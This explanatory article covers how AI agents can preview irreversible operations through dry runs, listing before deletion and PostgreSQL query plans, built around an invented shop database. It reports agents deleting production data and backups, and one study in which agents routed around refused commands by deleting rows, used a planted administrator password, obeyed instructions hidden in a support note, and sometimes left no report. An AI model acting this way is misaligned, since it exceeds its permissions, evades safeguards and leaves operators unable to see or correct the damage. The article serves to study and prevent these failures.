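# Previewing irreversible actions by AI agents: dry runs, query plans and listing before deletion

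## Irreversible operations by AI agents and what a preview is

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. Agents delete files, change database records and shut down rented servers, and some of these operations cannot be undone. A preview is a description of an operation's effects that is available before they become permanent, such as a list of the files a command would delete. The best-known kind is the dry run, a mode in which a tool goes through an operation without making its changes permanent. According to the Wordorigins entry *dry run* (2023), the term comes from American firefighting contests of the 1880s, in which teams laid out their hoses without water, and it had entered US Army slang by 1941.

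### Agents, tool calls and side effects

Someone who drags a photo to the bin on a computer can drag it back out. Programmers often work instead in a shell, a window that takes typed commands, where `rm photo.jpg` deletes the file immediately without moving it to a bin. Language models produce text, so agents built on them can use the shell as easily as programmers do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of an agent fit together. The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run one command, query or other operation. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then emits its next call. A session can run through hundreds of these rounds. Only the harness acts on files, with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can check or block a call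 before anything happens. Once it has handed a command to the shell, however, it no longer controls what the command does.

A side effect is a change that a tool call leaves behind, such as a deleted file, an altered record or a sent email. It can be hard to tell from a command's text what its side effects will be. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a runnable program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the command also reads the user's private login key and alters the shell configuration.

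A tool's side effects sometimes become permanent only after it has run. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines commit as the moment when a side effect becomes durable or externally visible and the software around the agent can no longer automatically roll it back. An edit to a scratch copy of a project commits when the edited file replaces the real one, and a message commits when it is sent. An `rm` command commits as soon as it runs. Databases can hold changes provisionally in a transaction, but only if someone opens one first. When Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents write to the database program SQLite, each update committed before the tool returned its answer, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

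### An invented example: the shop database

Suppose an online shop's database has a table of 10,000 customers and a table of 60,000 orders, and each order refers to the customer who placed it. The database's designer has to decide what happens to the orders when a customer is deleted. *Constraints*, part of the manual for the database program PostgreSQL, describes options that include refusing the deletion, blanking out the reference, and "cascade", which deletes the referring rows as well. The default usually produces an error, and the manual recommends against cascading when the two tables represent independent things. The shop's designer chose cascade anyway, so deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders.

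An employee asks an agent to remove 120 test accounts that the developers left behind. The agent writes:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

The condition after WHERE is the selector, the expression that determines which objects an operation affects. The percent signs stand for any run of characters, so the selector matches every address containing "test". This includes the 120 test accounts but also 60 real customers with addresses such as "contest@...". The statement is correctly formed and would delete all 180 customers along with 900 orders, even though the word "orders" does not appear in it.

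### When an operation is irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the earlier state in full.
2. The acting party can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An operation that fails any of these conditions is irreversible for the party that carried it out. Suppose the shop copies its database every night. The copy lacks today's orders, so it does not hold the full earlier state. If only an administrator can load the copy, the agent cannot use it to restore anything. And if an outside warehouse has already worked from the shortened list of orders, some parcels did not go out this morning, and restoring the deleted rows will not change that.

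Reversibility therefore depends on who is acting and what means they have. An administrator may be able to reverse a deletion that the agent cannot. A log of every change can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

Waghmare and Sufi use "irreversible" more narrowly. They sort operations into five classes and reserve the word for the last, which covers disclosures and unrecoverable destruction. A loss that takes a human or an outside process to repair is "hard to recover", one class lower. The wider sense suits previews better, because an agent that needs an administrator to repair a loss has already done something it cannot undo itself. Their scheme also separates restoration from compensation, in which a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent of the original state at a bounded cost. That equivalent can be nearly identical to the original, as when creating a certain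 kind of table in SQLite and then deleting it leaves an empty internal table behind, or very different, as when a shop refunds a customer whose order it has lost.

Restoring an exact earlier copy can also destroy data. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, a second writer changed a document after the agent's edit, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. The shop would have the same problem on a larger scale, because loading last night's copy over the live database would bring back the 60 customers but erase every order placed since then.

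Operations of this kind make up a small share of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls from limited context. The 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, includes actions that users may well have wanted, such as emailing a customer, so it does not measure mistakes. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files, and 40% of those with a known outcome described data or secrets that the user could not fully recover.

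Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents cause such losses. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, screened 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 with a language model and then by hand, and counted 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They did this work for Cyera, which sells security products, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) links the same problem to the launch of one of its products. Deletion of data or code is the largest category of damage, with 65 cases in the text and 69 in the accompanying chart. The three main categories add up to 218, so either some cases are counted twice or the tally is imprecise. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases for the first eleven months of 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which could reflect wider use of agents or more reporting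 as well as broader permissions. They acknowledge that their material leans towards incidents dramatic enough to become public. The 188 cases show that the problem recurs, but they reveal little about the risk of any one deployment, because the collection doesn't count the occasions on which nothing went wrong. For the same reason, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, decline to estimate failure rates from their own 487 records, 92 of which are failures without an adversary.

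### How a preview differs from other safeguards

Microsoft's *WhatIf, Confirm, and ValidateOnly switches* describes three easily confused options in the 2013 version of the mail server Exchange. Adding `WhatIf` to a command produces a preview, which shows the administrator which objects the command would affect and what would change, without changing anything. `Confirm` adds a confirmation prompt, which halts the command before each change and asks the administrator to acknowledge it. `ValidateOnly` runs a validity check, which tests whether the operation could go through. The shop's faulty DELETE statement would pass such a check. `WhatIf` and `Confirm` also exist in Microsoft's command shell PowerShell, and Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* explains that programmers can add them to the functions they write.

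A confirmation prompt pauses the operation, but the person learns only what the prompt displays. Agent harnesses commonly display the command. Someone who approves `cargo build` in the example from Zhong and colleagues sees an innocuous build command and learns nothing about the private key. In the shop, the prompt would show a DELETE statement with a plausible selector, but not the figure 180. A prompt can include a preview, for instance by listing the 180 addresses above the question. Exchange comes close by naming each object before changing it, but it also offers "Yes to All", which is tempting to anyone facing 180 questions in a row.

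Backups and undo commands are used after the commit. A backup is a stored copy of an earlier state, and an undo is an operation that reverses another one. Either can make an operation reversible if the three requirements hold. A preview cannot, because a deletion is just as permanent after someone has looked at the list of its targets. However, a preview gives someone the chance to cancel the operation, even when no later repair is possible. For example, someone can check a public message and its recipients before it goes out, although nobody can make its readers forget it afterwards.

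Recovery also depends on someone noticing the damage and on the means of recovery surviving it. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Halamish and Tokarev report that recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy, and that some recent data was never recovered. Undo commands can also be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit (one saved version) in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. The method restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge of two versions was still in progress.

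### The argument for previews

The argument that previews make irreversible actions safe runs as follows. If a preview reveals that a statement would delete 180 customers where the employee asked for 120, someone can stop the statement before it commits, and the mistake costs a few seconds. For this to work, five conditions must all hold:

- Coverage: a preview exists for the operation at all.
- Fidelity: the preview closely matches what the real run would do, including indirect effects such as the 900 orders.
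- Binding: what commits is the operation that the preview described, acting on the same state of the data.
- Reading: a person or a model examines the preview and draws the right conclusion from it.
- Enforcement: the operation cannot go ahead until a preview exists and someone, or some rule, has accepted it.

A preview fails to protect the data if any one of the five conditions fails. A preview that counts only customers would leave out the orders. A correct one would go out of date if a new customer signed up as "latest@..." before the real run, since that address also contains "test". If each condition held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold in about 59%. A safeguard that needs all five can therefore be much less reliable than any one of them, though the 90% is arbitrary and real failures are unlikely to be independent.

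A user who asks an agent for a preview may wrongly assume that the agent has to provide one. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports about three coding agents. Yan chose episodes with detailed reports, so the counts are not rates. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after damage had occurred. In one episode, a user of Google's Gemini CLI asked the agent, in effect, to leave recent files alone, show the old unused ones first and then delete them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A commenter pointed out that the request had no punctuation and could be read another way, and Yan treats the case as an ambiguous instruction combined with a missing confirmation step. On either reading, the user's only protection was an instruction that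 the model might not follow. There was no gate, meaning a check in the harness or the tool that holds an operation until a condition is met.

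## Listing the objects before deleting them

The Gemini CLI user who asked to see old notes before the agent deleted them wanted the simplest kind of preview, a list of what would be deleted. Almost any system that can delete objects by a selector can also list them by the same selector, so the preview usually takes only one extra command.

### How the check works

The agent first runs the selector in a read-only operation. Someone then compares the number of results with the number they expected and checks the names for anything that does not belong. The agent deletes only after this check, and it deletes exactly the objects on the list. The expected number has to come from outside the selector, for instance from the employee's request, because a reviewer can't tell that a count of 180 is wrong without knowing that there should be 120.

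Common systems offer these pairs of commands:

| Objects | List | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Database rows | `SELECT id, email FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` |
| Files in a folder | `find uploads -name '*test*' -print` | `find uploads -name '*test*' -delete` |
| Files that Git does not track | `git clean -d -n` | `git clean -d -f` |
| Files in Amazon's S3 storage | `aws s3 rm s3://shop-images/test/ --recursive --dryrun` | `aws s3 rm s3://shop-images/test/ --recursive` |
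| Programs running in Kubernetes | `kubectl get pods -l env=test` | `kubectl delete pods -l env=test` |

Kubernetes runs programs on groups of machines. A pod is the smallest unit it runs, and the `-l` option selects pods by their labels, or tags.

In SQL and Kubernetes, listing and deleting are different commands, so the agent has to copy the selector from one to the other without changing it. With `find`, the order of the arguments also matters. The program works through them from left to right, so `find uploads -delete -name '*test*'` reaches `-delete` before it checks the name and deletes everything in the folder.

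Adding `-x` to `git clean` makes it also remove ignored files, which often include passwords and local settings. Git keeps no copy of these files. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a programmer's guide to checking destructive commands, recommends inspecting the output of `git clean -fdxn` before authorising the clean-up.

### The shop's list

In the shop example, the SELECT statement returns 180 rows, but the employee expected 120. That mismatch alone is a reason to stop, and addresses such as "contest@..." in the results explain it. The agent can then write a narrower selector or delete only the 120 test accounts by their identifiers.

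The 900 orders do not appear on this list. A SELECT statement reads only the tables it names, and the cascade rule takes effect only when rows are deleted. Correcting the selector doesn't solve the problem, because deleting the 120 test accounts still deletes any orders that the developers placed with them. A second query could count the orders that refer to the selected customers, but someone has to know about the cascade to think of running it. PostgreSQL's completion message also omits the orders. It counts only rows deleted from the table named in the statement, so the faulty version would finish with the message `DELETE 180`.

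### What else a list leaves out

In Kubernetes, a Deployment keeps a certain number of pods running, and deleting it normally deletes its pods too. Storage is riskier because data can be lost. A program asks for disk space through an object called a claim, and in many installations deleting the claim also deletes the disk and its data. The ordinary listing of claims does not show whether this will happen.

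Links and mounted drives often cause problems when an agent deletes files. A link is an entry in one folder that points to a file or folder elsewhere. Deleting the link leaves its target alone, but a deletion script that follows the link deletes the target's contents. A mounted drive is a separate disk or network share that looks like an ordinary folder. A listing of only a project's top level may show a share that the whole office uses as a single folder called `archive`.

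Two programs can take the same path to mean different files. In a test layout from *The blast radius principle*, a link called `escape` sits in the folder `trusted` and leads outside it. In the path `trusted/escape/../victim`, the two dots mean "one folder up". A program that simplifies the path as text ends up at `trusted/victim`, while one that follows the link first ends up at a different file outside `trusted`. If the first program makes the list and the second deletes the files, the list is wrong even though nothing has changed in between.

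Long lists are often incomplete. Amazon's S3 returns at most 1,000 names per request, so a program that calls it directly must request each further page. `git clean` prints a whole untracked folder as one line, however many files it contains. Many harnesses shorten long output before the model receives it, and agents often limit a query to the first few rows. Suppose the shop's developers created their test accounts before the shop opened, so those accounts have the lowest identifiers. An agent that sorts by identifier and looks at the first 100 rows would see 100 test accounts and no real customers. A separate count would still return 180, so it is useful to request the count as well as the names.

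A complete list may not show what the objects are worth. In the same guide, a folder called `valuable` passes the check that a target is inside the project, and only a separate comparison with what the user authorised rules it out. Extra columns help. If the shop's list included each customer's number of orders and last order date, active customers would be much easier to spot, and the reader would at least notice the orders.

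A list also doesn't normally show which system it came from. Companies often keep a staging database, a separate copy for tests, next to the production database that serves real customers. If the shop copied its customers to staging last week, the same query returns almost the same 180 rows from both databases. An employee who believes they are working on staging would see nothing odd in a list from production. The agent can print the server's address and the database's name above the list, or run `kubectl config current-context` in Kubernetes, but somebody still has to know which server, database or context is the right one.

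### Deleting by identifier

The delete commands in the table run the selector a second time. It is safer to save the identifiers from the list and delete those:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id IN (17, 18, 23, ...)`

This statement can't delete the account of a customer who signs up as "latest@..." after the employee has looked at the list. It also removes the risk that the agent will make a mistake when copying or rewriting the selector, and it gives anyone who approves the deletion a fixed list of objects. The agent can keep the original condition by adding `AND email LIKE '%test%'`, so that the statement skips any account whose address has since changed and no longer contains "test".

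A deletion can go wrong even when the selector is correct. The CyberSec Guru, a security site, describes a case at a heritage project in Bengaluru, where Claude Code was supposed to clear an application's cache. The agent used `find` to select folders with "ache" in their names and passed each one to a small deletion script, where `$1` was supposed to stand for the folder's name. Because of a quoting mistake, the shell replaced `$1` with nothing before `find` had even started. The script's `rm -rf "$1"/*` therefore tried to delete everything on the file system that the account had permission to delete. A listing with the same `find` conditions would have shown the correct cache folders, so catching the error would have required printing the finished `rm` commands.

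Saving a list can introduce mistakes. `xargs` splits its input at spaces, so a file called `old notes.txt` becomes two targets, `old` and `notes.txt`, unless the agent tells `find` and `xargs` to use a different separator. Deleting by identifier also doesn't prevent cascading deletes, or deletions from the wrong database if the session is connected to it.

Some tools have a built-in way to tie approval to a list. In Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases, the older option `--accept-data-loss` approved whatever the command destroyed. Prisma's article *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how version 8 of its command for updating a database lists the destructive changes, such as dropping a particular column, and how the option `-y` accepts only the changes in the current plan. That plan covers changes to the database's structure,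 so it would not protect against the shop's DELETE statement.

### A study of agents with a listing tool

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents a listing tool in every trial but did not set out to measure the value of listing. They studied whether the model, the safeguards around it or the database program determines how much damage a mistake does. They are on the team that makes LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sells a commercial product. They registered their design and hypotheses before collecting data and label the analyses they added later.

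In one part of the study, a script rather than an agent applied 22 typical mistakes to four database programs. None of the programs could undo a committed mistake without preparation, though all could roll back at least some deletions inside an open transaction. The backups described in the makers' manuals restored all the protected records.

The agents worked on nine database programs: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, ClickHouse, Cassandra, MongoDB, Valkey, Kafka and OpenSearch. Each held data for an invented shop, with a production and a staging area, and every fiftieth production record counted as protected. An agent could run a statement, call `list_objects`, or file a final report. `list_objects` returned the names and sizes of objects such as tables, but never their contents. Each task came in three wordings, and most contained a hazard that the prompt did not mention, such as an ambiguous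 request to clean up staging. After each trial, a program compared the database with its earlier state instead of relying on the agent's report. Kaya and colleagues counted a permanent loss if protected records were still missing or wrongly altered after any recovery the database itself offered.

The study used six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. All six ran on one laptop. There were 9,468 trials, some with the database's default permissions and others with the narrower permissions its makers recommend.

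With default permissions, the four main models caused a permanent loss in 392 of 3,887 trials on the core tasks, or about 10%. The rate ranged from zero on Cassandra, which saves a copy before it drops or empties a table, to 15.5% on SQLite. Between models, it ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%.

In 215 of the 392 loss trials, the only protected records lost were in a backup copy of the orders table, and the originals survived. One task accounts for 154 of these. Its prompt named five tables that the application used and told the agent to remove everything else from production. The backup, `orders_backup`, was not among the five, so an agent that followed the instruction literally deleted it. The other 61 come from a task about a nearly full disk, in which agents dropped the backup to free space.

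The clean-up task shows the risk of deleting everything that is not on a list of things to keep. Anything left off that list by mistake is lost, whereas an item left off a list of things to delete survives. Whether the agents made a mistake is debatable, since they did what the prompt asked, but Kaya and colleagues count the deletion as a loss because an operator may depend on the backup. The agents could have used the listing tool to see a table with "backup" in its name, and a cautious person would probably have asked about it. Having the tool available did not prevent these losses, and a list of names and sizes could not have shown whether anyone still needed the table.

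The study can't show how much listing helps, because every agent had the listing tool. The main text doesn't report how often agents called it, so readers can't distinguish losses that followed a careful look at the list from losses that didn't. The tool also listed only whole tables, whereas the shop's employee needed to see which rows a WHERE clause would match. Agents could have run a SELECT statement to see those rows, but they weren't required to. A direct test would repeat the same tasks with and without a rule requiring agents to list objects before deleting them.

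The Valkey trials show how an agent can delete data in the wrong environment. Valkey keeps data in numbered databases, and in this study production was number 0, where every connection starts, while staging was number 1. The agents were told this in a note, but in 38 of the 57 Valkey trials that lost data under default permissions, the agent wiped data during a staging task without having switched databases. In 23 of these it emptied the current database, which was production, and in the other 15 it used a command that empties every database. Neither command takes a selector that the agent could first run as a read-only query, and a correct inventory of both databases does not show which one the session is using.

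Narrower permissions reduced losses more clearly on some databases than on others. On the eight programs that support them, trials with losses fell from 325 to 87, and much of that drop came from protecting the backup copy. On PostgreSQL, original records were lost in 21 trials under each set of permissions, because the narrower set still allowed agents to delete rows. When the database refused to empty or drop a table in the disk-space task, the agent deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In 24 of 4,032 trials with narrower permissions, agents used an administrator password that Kaya and colleagues had planted in the data, mostly after a refusal.

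Some agents also followed instructions they found in the data. One support note contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders, and agents that read it on the four SQL databases obeyed in 35% to 48% of cases. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent left no report that would show an operator what had happened, usually because it had reached its limit of 15 turns.

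These rates may not carry over to the agents that companies use, since the study included no frontier models. The 9,468 trials also provide less evidence than that many independent trials would, because each database had only 36 core task variants, and repeating a variant with the same model gave the same loss result in 94% to 96% of cases. With default permissions, the models succeeded on only 8% to 26% of simple control tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, so many of their errors there may come from not knowing how to use the database.

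### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on Windows. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. The details below therefore rely on the developer's account.

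The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent eleven repair tasks, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes without touching the working files. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

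The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. Antipov reports that its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. The agent reported that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

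None of these accounts mentions a listing before the deletion. Whether one would have helped depends on how the agent made it. A list that followed the junctions would have had about 55,550 entries, more than seven times as many as the mirror held, and that count should have alarmed anyone who knew the mirror's approximate size. The file names would have been less useful, since files reached through a junction can appear under the mirror's own path. A list that stopped at the junctions would have had about 7,332 files and looked correct. To be reliable, the list would have had to come from the same code as the deletion or show each file's real location.

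### A production database in the place of a test one

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* relies on a developer's report and dates the event to 28 July 2026. Two months earlier, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's production database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure and prints the differences. To work out one version, Prisma can replay the project's saved changes in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy it can wipe. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database. Madden explains that Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt, and that the manual warned against using the same address for both databases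 but could not prevent it.

Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that all 22 tables were affected. The site lost nearly 130 records about software tools, along with its users and reviews. Two tables vanished because the saved changes were out of date and did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The accounts do not mention a listing in this case either. The need for one is easy to miss, because the command contains no selector and no word such as "delete", and its purpose is to show differences, which makes it look like a preview itself. A list of the tables at the shadow address would have exposed the mistake at once, because a scratch database should contain nothing that anyone needs, and this one contained the site's users and reviews. To think of checking, the agent would have had to know that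 the command wipes its shadow database. According to Madden, version 8 of Prisma compares the two versions without connecting to any database, so it no longer uses a shadow address that could be set wrongly.

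## Database query plans as a preview

The agent had to write a SELECT statement to go with its DELETE so that it could list the shop's customers. A database can also preview the DELETE itself. If the agent puts `EXPLAIN` in front of a statement, PostgreSQL prints a query plan without running the statement. The plan lists the steps PostgreSQL would take and estimates how many rows each step would produce.

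Programmers mostly use query plans to find out why a query is slow, so the plans mainly contain information about performance. The additions to EXPLAIN in version 19 of PostgreSQL, for example, cover disk activity, log volume and expected cache use (PostgreSQL, 2026).

### How a database makes a plan

An SQL statement describes a result and leaves the method to the database. To find customers who match a condition, PostgreSQL can read the whole table and check every row. For some conditions it can instead use an index, a sorted structure that works like the index of a book. The planner compares these methods, called plans, and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* describes a plan as a tree of steps. The steps at the bottom read rows from tables, and the steps above them combine, sort or change those rows.

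The work a statement requires depends on how many rows match, which the planner can't determine before the statement runs, so it estimates the number from stored statistics. These include the size of each table, the most common values in each column, and a histogram that divides a column's values into ranges with equal numbers of rows. PostgreSQL collects these statistics from a random sample of each table. Its *Statistics Used by the Planner* says that the figures about columns are approximate even when they are fresh.

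To estimate the number of matching rows, the planner multiplies the size of the table by the condition's selectivity, the fraction of rows that should meet it. Tantor Labs' *How the Planner Uses Statistics*, a copy of a chapter from PostgreSQL's manual, works through an example with a table of 10,000 rows, in which one column holds the numbers from 0 to 9,999. The histogram has ten ranges, and the second runs from 993 to 1,997. The condition "less than 1,000" covers the whole first range and a sliver of the second:

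selectivity = (1 + (1000 − 993) / (1997 − 993)) / 10 ≈ 0.1007

This gives an estimate of 1,007 rows, and the true number is 1,000.

The shop's condition is harder to estimate, because an address containing "test" can fall anywhere in alphabetical order. PostgreSQL checks the pattern against the addresses in the histogram. With the default settings it checks 99 addresses, so one match produces an estimate of 10,000 / 99, or 101 rows. Two matches would produce an estimate of 202 rows, and no matches an estimate of one row.

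### The plan for the shop's DELETE

Suppose the customer table fills 120 disk pages, the blocks in which PostgreSQL stores data, and one address in the histogram contains "test". The plan for the agent's statement would look like this:

```
Delete on customers  (cost=0.00..245.00 rows=0 width=0)
  ->  Seq Scan on customers  (cost=0.00..245.00 rows=101 width=6)
        Filter: (email ~~ '%test%'::text)
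```

It is easiest to read from the bottom:

- `Filter` is the condition from the WHERE clause. PostgreSQL writes LIKE as `~~`.
- `Seq Scan` means that PostgreSQL reads the whole table in order and passes on the rows that meet the condition. It expects 101 of them. The two cost figures are for the work before the first row and for all the work, in arbitrary units where reading one page in sequence counts as 1. Here the total is 120 for the pages, 100 for handling 10,000 rows and 25 for checking the condition on each. The width is the average size of the rows passed on, in bytes.
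- `Delete` removes the rows that the scan has found.

The top line of the query plan shows `rows=0`, although the statement would delete 180 customers. The figure counts the rows that a step returns, and a DELETE normally returns none. The UPDATE example in PostgreSQL's current manual also shows 0 on the top line, with 100 on the scan below it.

Older versions repeated the scan's estimate on the top line. In January 2021, Tsunakawa, in *[bug?] EXPLAIN outputs 0 for rows and width in cost estimate*, asked PostgreSQL's developers whether the zero was a mistake. Thomas Munro replied that he had made the change deliberately. The estimate reappears if the statement ends in `RETURNING *`, which makes the statement output the rows it changed. The manual has not been fully updated and still says that the top line's estimate should ideally be close to the number of rows "returned, updated, or deleted".

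This detail could defeat an automatic check. EXPLAIN can print a plan in JSON, which programs can read easily. If a harness took the first row estimate from the JSON and blocked any deletion of more than 1,000 rows, it would let every ordinary DELETE through, including one that empties the table.

### What a plan tells a reviewer

A plan lists the tables that the statement reads or changes directly, which may include tables the statement doesn't name. Large tables are often split into smaller ones called partitions. In one of the manual's examples, an UPDATE names a single table, and the plan shows that it would change three others that hold the actual data.

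A plan also shows when a condition is missing. If the agent forgot its WHERE clause, the `Filter` line would disappear and the scan's row estimate would rise to about 10,000. Anyone who knows how to read a query plan would notice this quickly.

The planner's cost estimate is a poor measure of how much data a statement will delete. Without the WHERE clause, the statement deletes every customer instead of 180, but its estimated cost falls from 245 to 220 because PostgreSQL no longer has to check a condition on each row. The estimate leaves out the work of deleting the rows, since that work is the same however PostgreSQL finds them.

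The plan contains no addresses, so nobody could spot "contest@..." in it. It also leaves out the 900 orders, because PostgreSQL carries out a cascade through triggers, procedures that run automatically when rows change, and plain EXPLAIN does not show them. CYBERTEC's *Insert / Update / Delete / Merge (ModifyTable)*, a guide to reading plans, mentions triggers and the checking of references between tables as side effects in addition to finding the rows.

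### How far off the estimates can be

The best-known measurements come from *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), by Leis, Gubichev and colleagues. They loaded the film database IMDb into five database programs and compared the estimated row counts for 113 queries with the true counts. They expressed each error as a factor, so if the true count is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 are both wrong by a factor of 10.

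The queries contained 629 selections that each read a single table, as the scan in the shop's plan does. PostgreSQL's median error was a factor of 1.00, so at least half of its estimates were almost exact. One in ten was off by a factor of more than 2.08, one in twenty by more than 6.10, and the worst by 207. The worst estimate from one of the commercial programs was off by a factor of 104,000.

An estimate that is off by a factor of two is usually good enough for choosing a fast method. The shop's employee, however, has to tell 180 customers from 120, a difference of only a factor of 1.5. The estimate of 101 is close to the 120 that the employee expected, so it would reassure the employee when they should have stopped.

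Estimates are less accurate when a condition involves several tables. To delete customers who have never paid for an order, for example, the database has to combine customers with their orders, an operation called a join. Leis and colleagues found that PostgreSQL's estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. All five programs tended to estimate too few rows for queries with several joins. Underestimates are more dangerous for a reviewer than overestimates because they make a large deletion look small.

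A query plan can greatly underestimate how many rows a deletion will remove, because the planner normally treats conditions as independent and multiplies the fractions of rows expected to match each one. In an example table of postal codes from the PostgreSQL documentation, about 0.35% of the sampled rows have the city Washington and the state DC. Multiplying the frequencies of the city and the state gives 0.0027%, which is over a hundred times too low. If 10,000 customers were distributed in the same way, a DELETE with both conditions would remove about 35 of them, but the plan would show an estimate of one. An administrator can have PostgreSQL collect statistics on the two columns together, but has to know that they are related.

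Ten years later, *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers had not found a robust way to estimate row counts. Estimators based on machine learning do better on benchmarks, but companies have not widely adopted them, partly because they are expensive to train and behave unpredictably. The tendency to estimate too few rows may depend on the queries, since estimates on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark, become too high as the number of joins grows.

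These percentages don't translate directly into error rates for deletions. The 2015 tests used PostgreSQL 9.4, which is now very old, and Leis and colleagues do not claim that their hand-written queries represent real workloads. All the queries were SELECT statements, although a DELETE relies on the same kind of estimate to find its rows.

The shop can avoid the problem by counting the matching customers exactly, which takes a fraction of a second. A plan is more useful for a table with billions of rows, where an exact count can take a long time but PostgreSQL can still produce an estimate almost immediately. If the agent expects to delete a few thousand rows and the scan's estimate is 400 million, the agent has good reason to stop, even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

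### Statements that have no plan

PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* documentation lists the statements the command accepts: SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE, VALUES, EXECUTE, DECLARE, CREATE TABLE AS and CREATE MATERIALIZED VIEW AS. These statements read or write rows, so the planner has different methods to compare.

EXPLAIN does not accept three of the most destructive commands. DROP removes a whole table or database, TRUNCATE empties a table, and ALTER changes a table's structure, for instance by removing a column with all its data. DROP and TRUNCATE don't search for rows, so the planner has nothing to optimise. `EXPLAIN DROP TABLE orders` returns only a syntax error.

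Query plans therefore give the least coverage for the commands that could do the most damage. The plan for `DELETE FROM customers` shows a conspicuous estimate of 10,000 rows. `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` has no plan, and it would empty both the customer and order tables, including the orders of customers nobody meant to touch.

EXPLAIN fails on DROP and TRUNCATE, so a harness that requires a plan before every statement must either block these commands or let them through unchecked. Blocking them means a person has to review each one by other means, while letting them through means the harness checks the smaller deletions but not the largest. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, some agents that could not drop or empty a table deleted its rows instead. An agent whose DELETE failed a check on its plan could likewise try TRUNCATE.

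EXPLAIN can also miss deletions made by stored functions, which are small programs kept in the database. For a call such as `SELECT remove_test_accounts()`, the plan typically shows one step that returns one row, whatever the function deletes.

### EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement

Adding `ANALYZE` after `EXPLAIN` makes PostgreSQL execute the statement and print the actual times and row counts next to the estimates. Programmers use it to see where the planner's estimates were wrong. This is harmless with an ordinary SELECT, because PostgreSQL discards the results, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` deletes the 180 customers and their 900 orders.

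The PostgreSQL documentation warns that EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement, and recommends putting the command inside a transaction and rolling it back. Otherwise, the agent learns the true number of rows only after deleting them. The top line of the output shows zero actual rows, and the count of 180 customers appears on the scan below it. Another line shows how long the trigger that deleted the orders took and how many times it ran. The trigger ran once for each customer, so this line also shows 180, and the output doesn't show that 900 orders were deleted. EXPLAIN ANALYZE also leaves out deferred constraint triggers, a type of check that waits until the end of the transaction.

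The command names make this mistake more likely. `ANALYZE customers` is a separate, harmless command that refreshes the planner's statistics. Plain `EXPLAIN` is also harmless, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` can destroy data.

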